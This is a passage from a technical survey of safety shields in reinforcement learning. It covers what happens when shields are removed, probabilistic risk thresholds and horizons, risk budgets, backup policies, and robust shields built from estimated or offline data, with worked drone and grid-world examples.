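After shielded training, the agents remained nearly safe when the shield was switched off gradually, but not when it was switched off suddenly. The paper's summary describes them simply as remaining safe. A masked agent has no experience of the blocked actions, so when the mask is suddenly removed, it has to learn about them by trying them. During a gradual switch-off, only a few unsafe actions get through at first, and their negative rewards can teach the agent to avoid them before the shield is gone. Agents with a gradual switch-off also earned about as much reward as permanently shielded ones.

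These results do not show what happens if an engineer removes the shield after the policy has stopped learning. The 27 violations during learning would also be a serious drawback if each one destroyed a real drone.

### Removing a filter in 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues trained PPO agents to steer a point through a field of obstacles, then tested the finished policies. Their filter was based on a control barrier function *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter makes the smallest change to the agent's velocity that keeps *h* from falling faster than α*h* per second. An agent can therefore approach an obstacle quickly from a distance, but must slow down as it gets closer. Some agents also received a penalty for proposals that the filter corrected or would have corrected.

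The next table shows how often the agents reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments. The first two kinds of agent were not tested with the filter on.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Here, agents trained with the filter alone did worse than agents trained the ordinary way, at 38.7 against 51.4 per cent. The reward subtracted 1 for every collision, but a working filter prevents collisions, so an agent trained with one never receives that penalty.

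Agents trained with the penalty did well when the filter was off, whether or not they had trained with the filter. The difference between their success rates, 92.7 and 91.9 per cent, is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The filter made a clearer difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the agent's movement. The success rate was then 91.7 per cent with the filter and penalty, and 87.6 per cent with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the penalty alone did not.

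Gadipudi and colleagues found a more severe failure in teams of simulated robots that had to cross a shared space. SAC agents trained with a filter collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once the filter was turned off. The researchers blame the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described, and a lack of training data from near-collisions.

The researchers addressed each cause separately. They used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from executed actions, so that the agent would not overestimate the value of proposed actions that the filter had corrected. To supply the missing situations, they generated artificial states in which robots were about to collide, computed the filter's correction for each, and trained the policy to imitate it. No robot had to enter these states, so training remained free of collisions.

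The table below gives the results without the filter. All policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles. The last column gives results for the same policies, without retraining, in teams of 16 robots with two obstacles.

| Training with the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
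| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and imitation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| IQL and imitation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Imitation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

Imitating the filter removed the collisions in the small team, but the share of goals reached fell from about 100 to between 93 and 95 per cent. Keeping the filter on would have avoided little of this loss, since only about 95 per cent of robots reached their goals with it. The table includes no agent trained without the filter, so it cannot show how much of the 98.3 per cent is due to filtered training.

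Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on the danger that remains without the filter. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action breaks the filter's condition, and Δt the length of a time step. For robots that control their velocity directly,

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(now) − Δt · ν

If ν never exceeds ν_max, a robot that starts in the safe set keeps *h* at or above −ν_max/α. Old errors shrink by the factor 1 − αΔt at every step, so they do not accumulate. The filter keeps a safety margin ρ around each obstacle, so a collision requires *h* to fall below −ρ, which cannot happen while ν stays below αρ. With α = 2 per second and a margin of 0.1 metres, for example, a robot could approach an obstacle up to 0.2 metres per second faster than the filter allows without hitting it.

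The difficulty is knowing ν in every state the robots will reach. The proof uses the average imitation error to bound the probability of a collision, but only if the artificial training states cover those that occur in deployment. For robots that control their acceleration, like those in the table, the bound is too loose to be useful at the experiments' time step, so the researchers relied on tests.

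### Why the results differ

What happens when the shield is removed depends largely on what the agent could learn about danger beforehand. Behind a reliable shield, the agent has no accidents, so an ordinary accident penalty has no effect. A penalty for the shield's corrections gives the agent another reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions, and this accounts for most of the difference between 38.7 and 92.7 per cent in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

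Such a penalty may not be enough in harder settings. Gadipudi and colleagues applied the method of Yang and colleagues to robots that controlled their acceleration and sensed only their surroundings. Without the filter, a single robot collided in 2.7 per cent of episodes, while three robots among four obstacles collided in 44 per cent and reached only 11 per cent of their goals. The penalty discourages a robot from approaching any obstacle, but in a crowded space every route passes close to one.

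Agents that keep learning after the shield is switched off can correct their mistakes, as in the experiments of Carr and colleagues. A policy that will no longer learn can't do this, so the right test is to freeze it, remove the shield and run it in a simulator, including in situations more crowded or more disturbed than those in training. The unshielded agent in the comparison should also have a well-tuned penalty for violations. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, agents trained with a penalty instead of a safeguard were consistently among the best when tested without the safeguard, although they committed violations during training.

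Even a perfect test record is weaker than a shield's guarantee. The locally sensing policies of Gadipudi and colleagues had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, 300 in each of six settings. At 95 per cent confidence, the average collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600 episodes, and the rate in any single setting could be as high as about one in 100.

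## Choosing how cautious the shield is

The more possible behaviour an engineer allows for in the abstract model, the more actions the shield blocks. In the water-tank example, the level can rise by at most 2 litres a second, and the shield lets the valve open at any level up to 93 litres. If the engineer allows for an inflow of 3 litres a second instead, a valve locked open for three seconds could add 9 litres. The shield then lets the valve open only up to 90 litres, so that the level cannot exceed 99. This lowers the return only if a good policy would have opened the valve at 91, 92 or 93 litres.

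The loss is easier to see when the shield blocks a route. Suppose a drone earns 1 for a delivery, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the drone can choose between a safe route of 5 steps and a detour of 12. If the shield blocks the short route, the best attainable return falls from 0.95⁵ = 0.77 to 0.95¹² = 0.54. More training cannot recover the difference, because 0.54 is the return for flying the detour perfectly. In general, a detour of k extra steps multiplies the return by γᵏ. The loss here is 30 per cent, but with γ = 0.99 the same detour would reduce the return by only 7 per cent, so percentage losses from experiments with different discount factors are not comparable.

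### Worst-case and probabilistic models

Part of this caution comes from treating rare events like common ones. Suppose the tank gains 3 litres in one second out of every 1,000, at random, and never more than 2 litres in any other second. If the valve opens at 91 litres, the tank overflows only after three 3-litre seconds in a row, which has a probability of one in a billion. At 92 litres, at least two of the three seconds must bring 3 litres, which has a probability of at most about 3 in a million. At 93 litres, at least one must, with a probability of at most about 3 in 1,000. A worst-case shield forbids opening the valve at any of these levels because an overflow is possible at each.

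Könighofer and colleagues recommend worst-case models when there is too little data to estimate probabilities or when another agent may be hostile. For sensors and motors that seldom fail, they consider a model without failures too optimistic and one in which the sensors always fail too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities in the model and blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold.

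Let x(s, k) be the lowest probability of a violation within k steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise x(s, 0) = 0, and for larger k

x(s, k) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) · x(s′, k − 1)

with the sum over all next states s′. The risk of an action over the horizon h, and the blocking rule, are then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

allowed(s) = {a : risk(s, a) ≤ ε}

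Computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. If no action in a state meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's tool allows only the least risky ones, so a small change in ε has no effect there.

### Setting the threshold and the horizon

A higher ε allows more actions, while a longer horizon raises the calculated risks and so allows fewer. Suppose a drone hovers at the entrance to an alley. Flying through takes three moves, each with a 5 per cent chance of a crash, and the drone cannot turn round inside. The risk of entering is 0.05 over one step, 1 − 0.95² = 0.098 over two, and 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143 over three or more. With ε = 0.1, a shield with a three-step horizon keeps the drone out. A shield with a two-step horizon allows it to enter and to make every later move, although the whole crossing has a risk of 0.143.

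*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) shows this problem in the arcade game Pac-Man, where an agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games, it raised the win rate from 4 to 84 per cent with one ghost and from 4 to 40 per cent with two. With three ghosts the rate rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four the agent never won, with or without the shield. The researchers say ten steps were too few to keep the agent from being encircled, but the mazes also grew with the number of ghosts, so the short horizon may not be the only reason.

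A horizon that is too long can make the threshold useless. Suppose a drone's safest action is to hover, which still carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash at every step. Its lowest possible crash risk is then 10 per cent over 20 steps, 39 per cent over 100, and 100 per cent over an infinite horizon. With ε = 0.1, hovering is just within the threshold over 20 steps. Over 100 steps every action exceeds it, and the shield allows only the least risky ones. Könighofer and colleagues therefore suggest basing the horizon on the task, using for example the mission length, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate over longer horizons.

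The risk threshold and the number of steps it covers are meaningful only together. A threshold of 5 per cent over 20 steps does not guarantee a risk of at most 5 per cent over a flight of 200 steps.

### The windy drone

In Könighofer and colleagues' windy-city demonstration, each grid cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone that way. The table compares the unshielded drone with drones whose shields had a 20-step horizon and an ε of 0, 0.03 or 0.05, after about 400,000 training steps.

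| Agent | Learned route | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | High, reached early |
| ε = 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | High, reached early |
| ε = 0 | All the way round a building | Lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |

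The number of violations fell with ε.

The two drones that were permitted some risk earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the zero-risk drone. They flew further than the unshielded drone, so they probably outperformed it by having fewer crashes, which the reward function penalised. They outperformed the zero-risk drone mainly by taking a shorter route through the passage between the buildings, which the zero-risk shield closed.

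Raising ε from 0 to 0.03 opened that passage, but raising it further to 0.05 did not open a better one. As the threshold rises, return can therefore jump when a useful route becomes available and otherwise stay almost level. In the slippery lava task of Pranger and Könighofer, agents also reached a high reward early whether the threshold was 1 or 0.1 per cent. An engineer who tests only two thresholds can easily miss the jump, or conclude from a flat stretch that a more cautious shield does not reduce return.

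### Why a threshold does not limit the total risk

The blocking rule explains why the total risk reached 0.34 in the four-step example of Könighofer and colleagues, despite a limit of 0.1. At every step, the risk of the dangerous action B is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, because an agent that survives B can choose the harmless action A afterwards. A shield with a threshold of ε = 0.1 therefore allows B all four times.

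Lowering ε does not solve the problem, because any threshold below 0.1 blocks B completely, even though using it once would satisfy the rule. Jansen and colleagues describe a stricter shield that calculates each action's risk by assuming the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. In this example, that shield would leave the agent no permitted action at the first step. It would block even A, because three Bs could follow, with a total risk of 0.27.

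A shield that records earlier choices can allow B exactly once. But Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not always enough. For every tolerated risk between 0 and 1, they construct a small MDP in which no shield can both keep every agent within that risk limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

This example illustrates their argument with invented numbers. The wind blows a drone to the left or right of a tower with equal probability. Each side has a shortcut with a crash risk of 0.2, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and is safe, but a policy that takes both has a total risk of 0.2. When the drone is on the left and proposes the shortcut, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the drone would have done on the right, which the shield cannot observe. To keep the total risk within the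 limit, the shield must therefore block at least one shortcut, which interferes with the safe policy that takes only that shortcut.

Heck and colleagues propose several ways to choose how cautious the shield is. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each part by the probability of getting that far, and assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else, while their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous. A saturated shield stays within the limit but could not allow any further policy without exceeding it. For both examples, the table gives the largest total risk an agent could run under each definition if it does not choose at random.

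| Shield | When it allows B | Total risk | Shortcuts it allows | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | Never | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| Threshold ε = 0.1 | At every step | 0.34 | Neither | 0 |
| Optimistic | Once | 0.1 | Both | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic | Only at the fourth step, after three As | 0.1 | Neither | 0 |
| Saturated | Once | 0.1 | One of the two | 0.1 |

The ordinary threshold is too loose in one example and too strict in the other, where it blocks both shortcuts. It blocks them because each has a risk of 0.2 once the wind has blown, and the shield does not account for the 50% chance that the drone would have ended up on the other side.

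Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield by starting from the zero-risk shield and going through a log of the agent's choices. They permit another choice only if the worst total risk stays within the limit. The order of the log affects which choices they permit. For example, if the left shortcut saves one step and the right one saves seven, but the left one appears first, the drone keeps the less useful shortcut.

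In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, an agent trained for reward alone fell into the pit with probability 0.125. The zero-risk shield allowed 2 per cent of the agent's choices. The shield built from a log allowed 20 per cent with a tolerated risk of 0.1, and 97 per cent with a tolerated risk of 0.2, a limit the agent already met without a shield. In the smaller drone-delivery model, the share allowed rose only from 22 to 26 per cent as the tolerance rose from 0.01 to 0.05, then reached 66 per cent at 0.2. The pessimistic shield was also safe, but in these tests it allowed barely more choices than the zero-risk shield.

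### Carrying a risk budget in the state

The agent can also decide for itself where to spend the permitted risk. This is the idea behind the 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which learned more slowly than unshielded PPO in their six environments. They add a number q to each state, the largest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. With every action, the agent also proposes a budget q′(s′) for each possible next state. For a single action a, the proposal must satisfy two conditions:

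Σ P(s′|s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the minimum probability of ever reaching a violation from s′. The first condition keeps the average of the next-state budgets within the current budget. The second ensures that the agent can meet each next-state budget. If the agent chooses randomly between actions, the first condition applies to the average over those actions.

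In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. The bad state needs a budget of 1, so choosing B uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves nothing for later steps. Choosing A leaves the budget unchanged. Beside the tower, the drone can assign a budget of 0.2 to the left and 0 to the right, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. The drone sets both budgets before the wind blows, so the shield no longer has to estimate what would have happened on the other side.

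Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and budget keeps the total risk within the limit. If β is exact, the best of these policies has the same return as the best safe policy, so excess blocking doesn't reduce the return. If β is only close, the return approaches that value as β becomes more accurate, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. Ordinary value iteration, which repeats the recursion above until the values settle, approaches the least risk from below, so it could approve budgets that no policy can meet. The researchers therefore use interval iteration, which also supplies an upper bound.

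In the four grid tasks with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, shielded agents came close to that maximum under risk limits of 1 or 5 per cent. The reward is the same for a long route as for a short one, so the total does not measure how much time a detour would add.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) tracks a cost budget without a model of the environment. A neural network estimates the least future cost of each action. If the agent's choice would exceed the budget, the algorithm mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average cost back within the budget. In the introductory example, the expected cost may be at most 0.5, and the best safe policy takes a risky action half the time. A classical shield rules out this policy because it always blocks the risky action.

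The guarantee is weaker than one based on a known model, because the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ_c), where Δ is the network's largest error and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The paper proves near-optimal return only for environments without randomness, and tests the algorithm on six simulated tasks with three seeds each. On the two tasks of driving to a goal among hazards, the algorithm had a lower return than two constrained-learning methods, CPO and FOCOPS, but both exceeded the cost limit. The lower return may therefore come from keeping to that limit rather than from excess caution.

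### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A fixed threshold is awkward where every action is dangerous. If the available actions have risks of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.50, none passes ε = 0.1, and a shield that falls back on the least risky action also blocks the second, which is almost as safe. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available:

allowed(s) = {a : δ · risk(s, a) ≤ least risk in s}

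The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. When δ = 0.8, it allows actions with up to 1.25 times the lowest risk, so the first two actions pass.

The same rule is very strict where there is little danger. If the least risk is 0.001, δ = 0.8 blocks an action with a risk of 0.002. If the least risk is zero, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries risk. This was the case in all four models of Heck and colleagues, where the relative shield acted exactly like a zero-risk shield. A variant that allows a fixed amount above the least risk often blocked either nothing or almost as much as the zero-risk shield. On the drone-delivery model with a tolerated risk of 0.2, it allowed every choice of the reward-seeking agent, which then crashed with probability 0.24. A relative threshold therefore suits environments where some risk is unavoidable almost everywhere,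 but it does not limit the total risk.

Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. This takes no new computation, because the shield already stores the risks. But the argument that a convergent algorithm still converges with a shield applies only if the shield is fixed, not while δ keeps changing.

They also tried shielding only some decisions. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more crossings made little further difference. The dangerous encounters were concentrated near the exit, where all the vehicles had to deliver their packages.

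### Timid fallback actions

A shield that replaces actions can reduce the return even when it intervenes at the right moments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed switching between a learned policy and a backup policy while the agent runs. Like the rollout-based filter for the simulated car, this shield simulates what would happen after the proposed action. If the simulation shows that the backup policy could not then bring the agent to a stable safe state, such as standing still, the backup policy takes over.

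The backup policy affects the return in two ways. First, it determines which states count as safe. A drone flying at 4 metres per second needs 4²/(2 × 1) = 8 metres to stop if the backup policy brakes at 1 metre per second squared, but only 4 metres if it brakes twice as hard. With the weaker backup, the shield prevents the drone from flying towards a wall at that speed once it is 8 metres away, which is excess blocking if the drone could easily turn aside.

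Second, the backup policy determines what happens after an intervention. If it always halts in front of an obstacle, the drone may spend much of its training standing still. A route round the obstacle may still be open, and a drone that proposed it would get through, so this loss belongs to the learning shortfall. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure it as recovery regret:

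RR = E[I(s) · (V*(s) − Q*(s, backup action))]

I(s) is 1 where the backup policy takes over and 0 elsewhere. V* is the best value attainable from s, and Q* is the value of taking the backup action once and acting optimally afterwards. The average is over the states the agent visits, with later visits discounted. Small losses add up if interventions are frequent. Suppose the backup takes over on 10 per cent of these visits and loses 0.2 in value each time. The regret is then 0.02, which contributes 0.02/(1 − γ) to the lost return, or 0.4 with γ = 0.95.

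Banerjee and colleagues replace the backup action with a short plan. Their planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximizes the reward over the next n steps plus the learned value of the final state. The original backup policy must still be able to bring the agent to safety from every state along the way. In their illustration, the agent goes around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it, as it did under the old method. The learned value also leads the planner to avoid a puddle beyond its horizon.

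The regret provably falls exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but the computation grows exponentially too. Across 13 benchmarks, the trained agents triggered the shield 76 per cent less often than with ordinary model predictive shielding and received 29 per cent more reward. The planner does not reduce excess blocking, because the original backup policy still determines which states are safe. For example, a drone with weak brakes would still have to slow down 8 metres from the wall.

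Shields based on risk thresholds offer a similar choice. Pranger and Könighofer let the user replace an unsafe action with a fixed action, the safest action, or the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value. The safest action may take the agent further from danger than the threshold requires, and possibly further from its goal.

### Finding out whether a shield blocks too much

A low reward alone does not reveal the cause, so the engineer has to rule out the alternatives in turn.

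1. Train for longer and with several seeds. If the task reward keeps rising, at least part of the loss is a learning shortfall. A reward that levels off proves little by itself, because an agent can also get stuck on a poor policy that the shield does not require.
2. Run a simple hand-written or planned policy through the shield. If it earns much more than the learned policy, the shield permits better behaviour and the problem lies in the learning. In the detour example, an agent stuck at 0.45 still has 0.09 to gain from training, but the other 0.23 is out of reach.
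3. Run a policy that is known to be safe enough, and count how often the shield interferes. Every intervention is then excess blocking. Heck and colleagues had such a case, a cautious drone with a crash probability of 0.014. Even with a tolerated risk of 0.05, the zero-risk shield blocked 45 per cent of its choices, and the shield built up during operation blocked 19 per cent.
4. Find the blocks that matter. For each state where the shield intervenes, multiply the frequency of visits by the difference in value between the blocked action and the best permitted one. Estimate these values in a simulator, because an agent that has never taken the blocked action has no reliable estimate of its own.
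5. For the most expensive blocks, trace the sequence of events that makes the action unsafe in the model. If the real environment cannot produce it, refine the model. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, name coarse abstractions as a source of overly restrictive shields. If the sequence is possible but very rare, a probabilistic shield may allow the action, provided the specification tolerates some risk. If the action breaks the specification often enough to matter, the loss comes from the safety rule.
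6. Vary ε and h in the simulator, and plot both the task reward and the share of whole episodes with a violation. A new ε needs only a new comparison with the stored risks, while a new h needs a new calculation. Look for the threshold at which a useful route opens, and choose it only if the measured risk per episode is acceptable.
7. Change the fallback action while leaving the permitted actions as they are. If the reward rises, the shield was intervening in acceptable places but substituting poor actions.

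## Shielding with an estimated model or wrong assumptions

A risk threshold is less reliable when the risk figures it is applied to are inaccurate. Engineers usually have to estimate these figures from flight logs or simulator runs, and a shield built on the best single estimate treats that estimate as exact. Suppose a drone crashes on 6 per cent of its flights through an archway, and the rule allows 5 per cent. In 50 test flights, it has a 42 per cent chance of crashing at most twice. The estimated risk would then be 4 per cent or less, and the shield would allow an action it should block.

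The alternative is to build the shield for the worst of the models consistent with the data. This shield is safe as long as the true model is among them, but it also blocks some safe actions. More data rules out more models, so the shield blocks fewer safe actions.

### How many flights an action needs

In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. After k crashes in n flights, its upper end is the crash probability u for which

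P(at most k crashes in n flights) = τ/2

Here τ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. With τ = 0.05, a drone with crash probability u would have this few crashes only 2.5 per cent of the time. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(2/τ)/(2n)) to the estimate. This is simpler but gives wider intervals.

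The next table applies both bounds to a drone that crashes on 2 per cent of its test flights.

| Flights | Crashes | Best estimate | Clopper–Pearson upper bound | Hoeffding upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 10.6% | 21.2% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 5.04% | 11.6% |
| 250 | 5 | 2% | 4.6% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

With a threshold of 5 per cent, a best-estimate shield allows the action in every row. A worst-case shield that uses the Clopper–Pearson bound blocks the action after 200 flights and allows it after 250. With Hoeffding's bound, it needs about 2,050 flights to allow the action. Even if no flight crashes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 7.1 per cent after 50 flights and takes 72 flights to fall below 5 per cent.

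All of a shield's intervals must be right at once, so the engineer has to divide the accepted error among them. If a model has 10,000 uncertain transitions and the total error may be 5 per cent, each interval may miss the true value with probability 0.000005. Hoeffding's bound then requires about 7,200 flights for each action instead of 2,050. This is only 3.5 times as many because the required number depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

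### From intervals to a shield

An MDP with a set of possible probabilities for each action is called a robust MDP. To find the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee, the calculation lets an imaginary adversary choose the probabilities:

β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′)

The maximum is taken over all probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1, and β is 1 in states that violate the specification. Small margins accumulate over several steps. If a drone has to pass through three archways, each with an estimated crash risk of 2 per cent, the estimated total risk is 5.9 per cent. With the upper bound of 3.1 per cent per archway from 1,000 flights, the total is about 9 per cent.

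Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine this calculation with the risk budgets of their 2025 shield. They prove that the new shield keeps the total risk within the limit for every model in the set, and that its best return approaches that of the best safe policy as the data accumulate. The proof says little about how fast this happens. In the discounted case, part of its error term is

γᵀ + Tη/(κ + Tη)

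where η is the largest error in the learned probabilities, κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement, and T is a number of steps chosen to make the sum as small as possible. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05, η = 0.001 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the lost return is at least 181, although no two policies can differ by more than 200. The actual loss can be far smaller, so experiments are a better guide.

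The experiments used two versions each of a video-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state and compared four shields:

| Shield | What it has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known model | The true probabilities | Reference for reward and safety |
| Best estimate | Observed frequencies | Often high reward, but often below the required safety with small or moderate samples |
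| Robust, known graph | Intervals, plus a list of which transitions exist | Met the safety requirement; reward rose with the sample size |
| Robust, unknown graph | Intervals, plus the smallest probability any transition can have | The same, but needed a minimum number of samples |

The last shield needs extra samples because data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1 per cent, 368 samples that all lead to the same cell rule out any other outcome at τ = 0.05. With fewer samples, the shield has to allow for an unseen outcome.

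With too few samples, sometimes no robust shield existed. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no policy could meet the requirement under the worst-case probabilities. With large samples, both robust shields came close to the known-model shield in reward.

The safety measurements use only 15 test episodes and three seeds, too few to distinguish a 95 per cent success rate from 99 per cent, so the main evidence that the robust shields are safe is the proof. The method also requires a simulator in which the researchers can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Collecting the same data with a real drone would cause the accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent.

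### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline RL, the agent cannot collect more data, so the engineer has to accept whatever caution the dataset requires. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* starts from a dataset recorded by an existing policy, the baseline. The paper builds intervals with Hoeffding's inequality and blocks every action whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold.

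They added this shield to two algorithms for improving on a baseline. One of them, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever the dataset contains too few examples of an action. That is dangerous if the baseline is unsafe, so they first removed the actions the shield blocks from the baseline and divided their probability equally among the allowed ones.

They repeated every experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks and reported the average return of all runs and of the worst 10. The shield generally improved the worst runs more than the average. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 10 shielded runs had a higher average return than the unshielded runs as a whole at every dataset size. Unsafe states carried a negative reward in all four benchmarks, so part of this gain comes from fewer accidents rather than better task performance.

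On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded agents were too cautious to reach the goal when they had little data. They avoided the holes but earned almost no reward. The unshielded agents also failed to reach the goal, and they fell into holes.

A single threshold does not suit every dataset size. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline became worse with more data, because narrower intervals let riskier actions pass. In the archway example, an engineer who wanted to allow the action after 50 flights would have to raise the threshold to 11 per cent. After 1,000 flights, the same threshold would also admit an action that crashes 9 per cent of the time. It is therefore better to base the threshold on the acceptable risk and let the interval account for the uncertainty, even if the first shield is too cautious to be useful.

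### Updating the shield during training

An agent that is still learning can collect the missing data itself. In the adaptive method of Brorholt and colleagues, the engineer supplies the list of possible transitions, and the algorithm estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. By default, it recomputes the probability intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes, with a risk threshold of 5 per cent over 100 steps. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows actions whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the safest action's.

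At first the shield has no data, so every action looks too dangerous and the shield relies on this fallback rule. In four of the five environments, it judged most actions by the threshold after one or two updates. The default intervals are narrower than Hoeffding's but carry no statistical guarantee. The Hoeffding version needed more data and sometimes never became precise enough.

In most environments, the adaptive agent had about as many violations during training as the agent with the oracle shield, which uses the true probabilities. The effect on reward varied, and was large in the gravity environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows results for the final policies, averaged over 100 runs.

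| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle shield, 100 steps | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield, 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive shield, 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive shield, 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The oracle agent earned about 10 less than the unshielded one, and the adaptive agent with the same horizon earned nearly 12 less than the oracle agent. The second gap comes from not knowing the probabilities, since the two shields differ in nothing else. It includes both excess blocking and poorer learning. The longer horizon made the adaptive shield even more cautious.

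Assuming the worst-case probabilities in each interval did not always produce safer policies. In one task, an aircraft had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Untried routes kept their wide intervals and so looked more dangerous, and the shield kept the agent on the familiar route. An optimistic shield, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in each interval, allows untried routes until experience shows that they are unsafe.

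More frequent updates did not reliably help either. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 and no unsafe episodes, while updating every 2,000 gave a reward of 12.92 but made about 8 per cent of episodes unsafe. In another environment, which has holes and goals, updating every 500 episodes gave the highest reward. An engineer therefore has to tune the update interval for each task.

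### Continuous states

When states are continuous, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so it cannot estimate probabilities by counting outcomes in each state. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura et al., 2026) assumes that known features φ(s, a) describe each state and action, and that the probability of any outcome is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown but the same for every state and action, so data from one state help estimate the probabilities in others.

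The result is a probabilistic version of the winning region, a set in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For one step, the shield allows an action if

θ · φ(s, a) − βσ(s, a) ≥ 1 − ε

The first term estimates the probability of staying in the set, with weights θ fitted by regression. The second is a safety margin, which is larger when the data contain few similar states and actions. If the estimate is 0.99 and ε is 0.05, the action passes with a margin of 0.02 but not with 0.06. As with the archway, only the amount of relevant data differs between the two cases.

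The algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the safety rule and repeatedly removes those without an acceptable action. The data used to find the remaining set may by chance make it look safer than it is, so Hashimoto and colleagues test each candidate set on a fresh dataset before using it. The method also needs a small safe set to start from.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained DQN and SARSA agents with 30 seeds each. The shield raised the number of runs without a violation from 9 to 30 for both algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA. They suggest that the shield restricted the fast movements the car needs, though differences of this size could also be due to chance. The formal guarantee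 holds only if the features describe the car's motion correctly, an assumption they treat as a convenient approximation.

### When an assumption fails

Intervals allow for wrong probabilities, but not for events the model excludes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, such an event leads to the paradise state, where the shield no longer blocks any action. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) instead revise the specification and compute a new shield while the agent is running.

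They write specifications in GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a part of LTL that separates what the engineer assumes about the environment from what the system must guarantee:

(start_env ∧ G step_env ∧ GF recur_env) → (start_sys ∧ G step_sys ∧ GF recur_sys)

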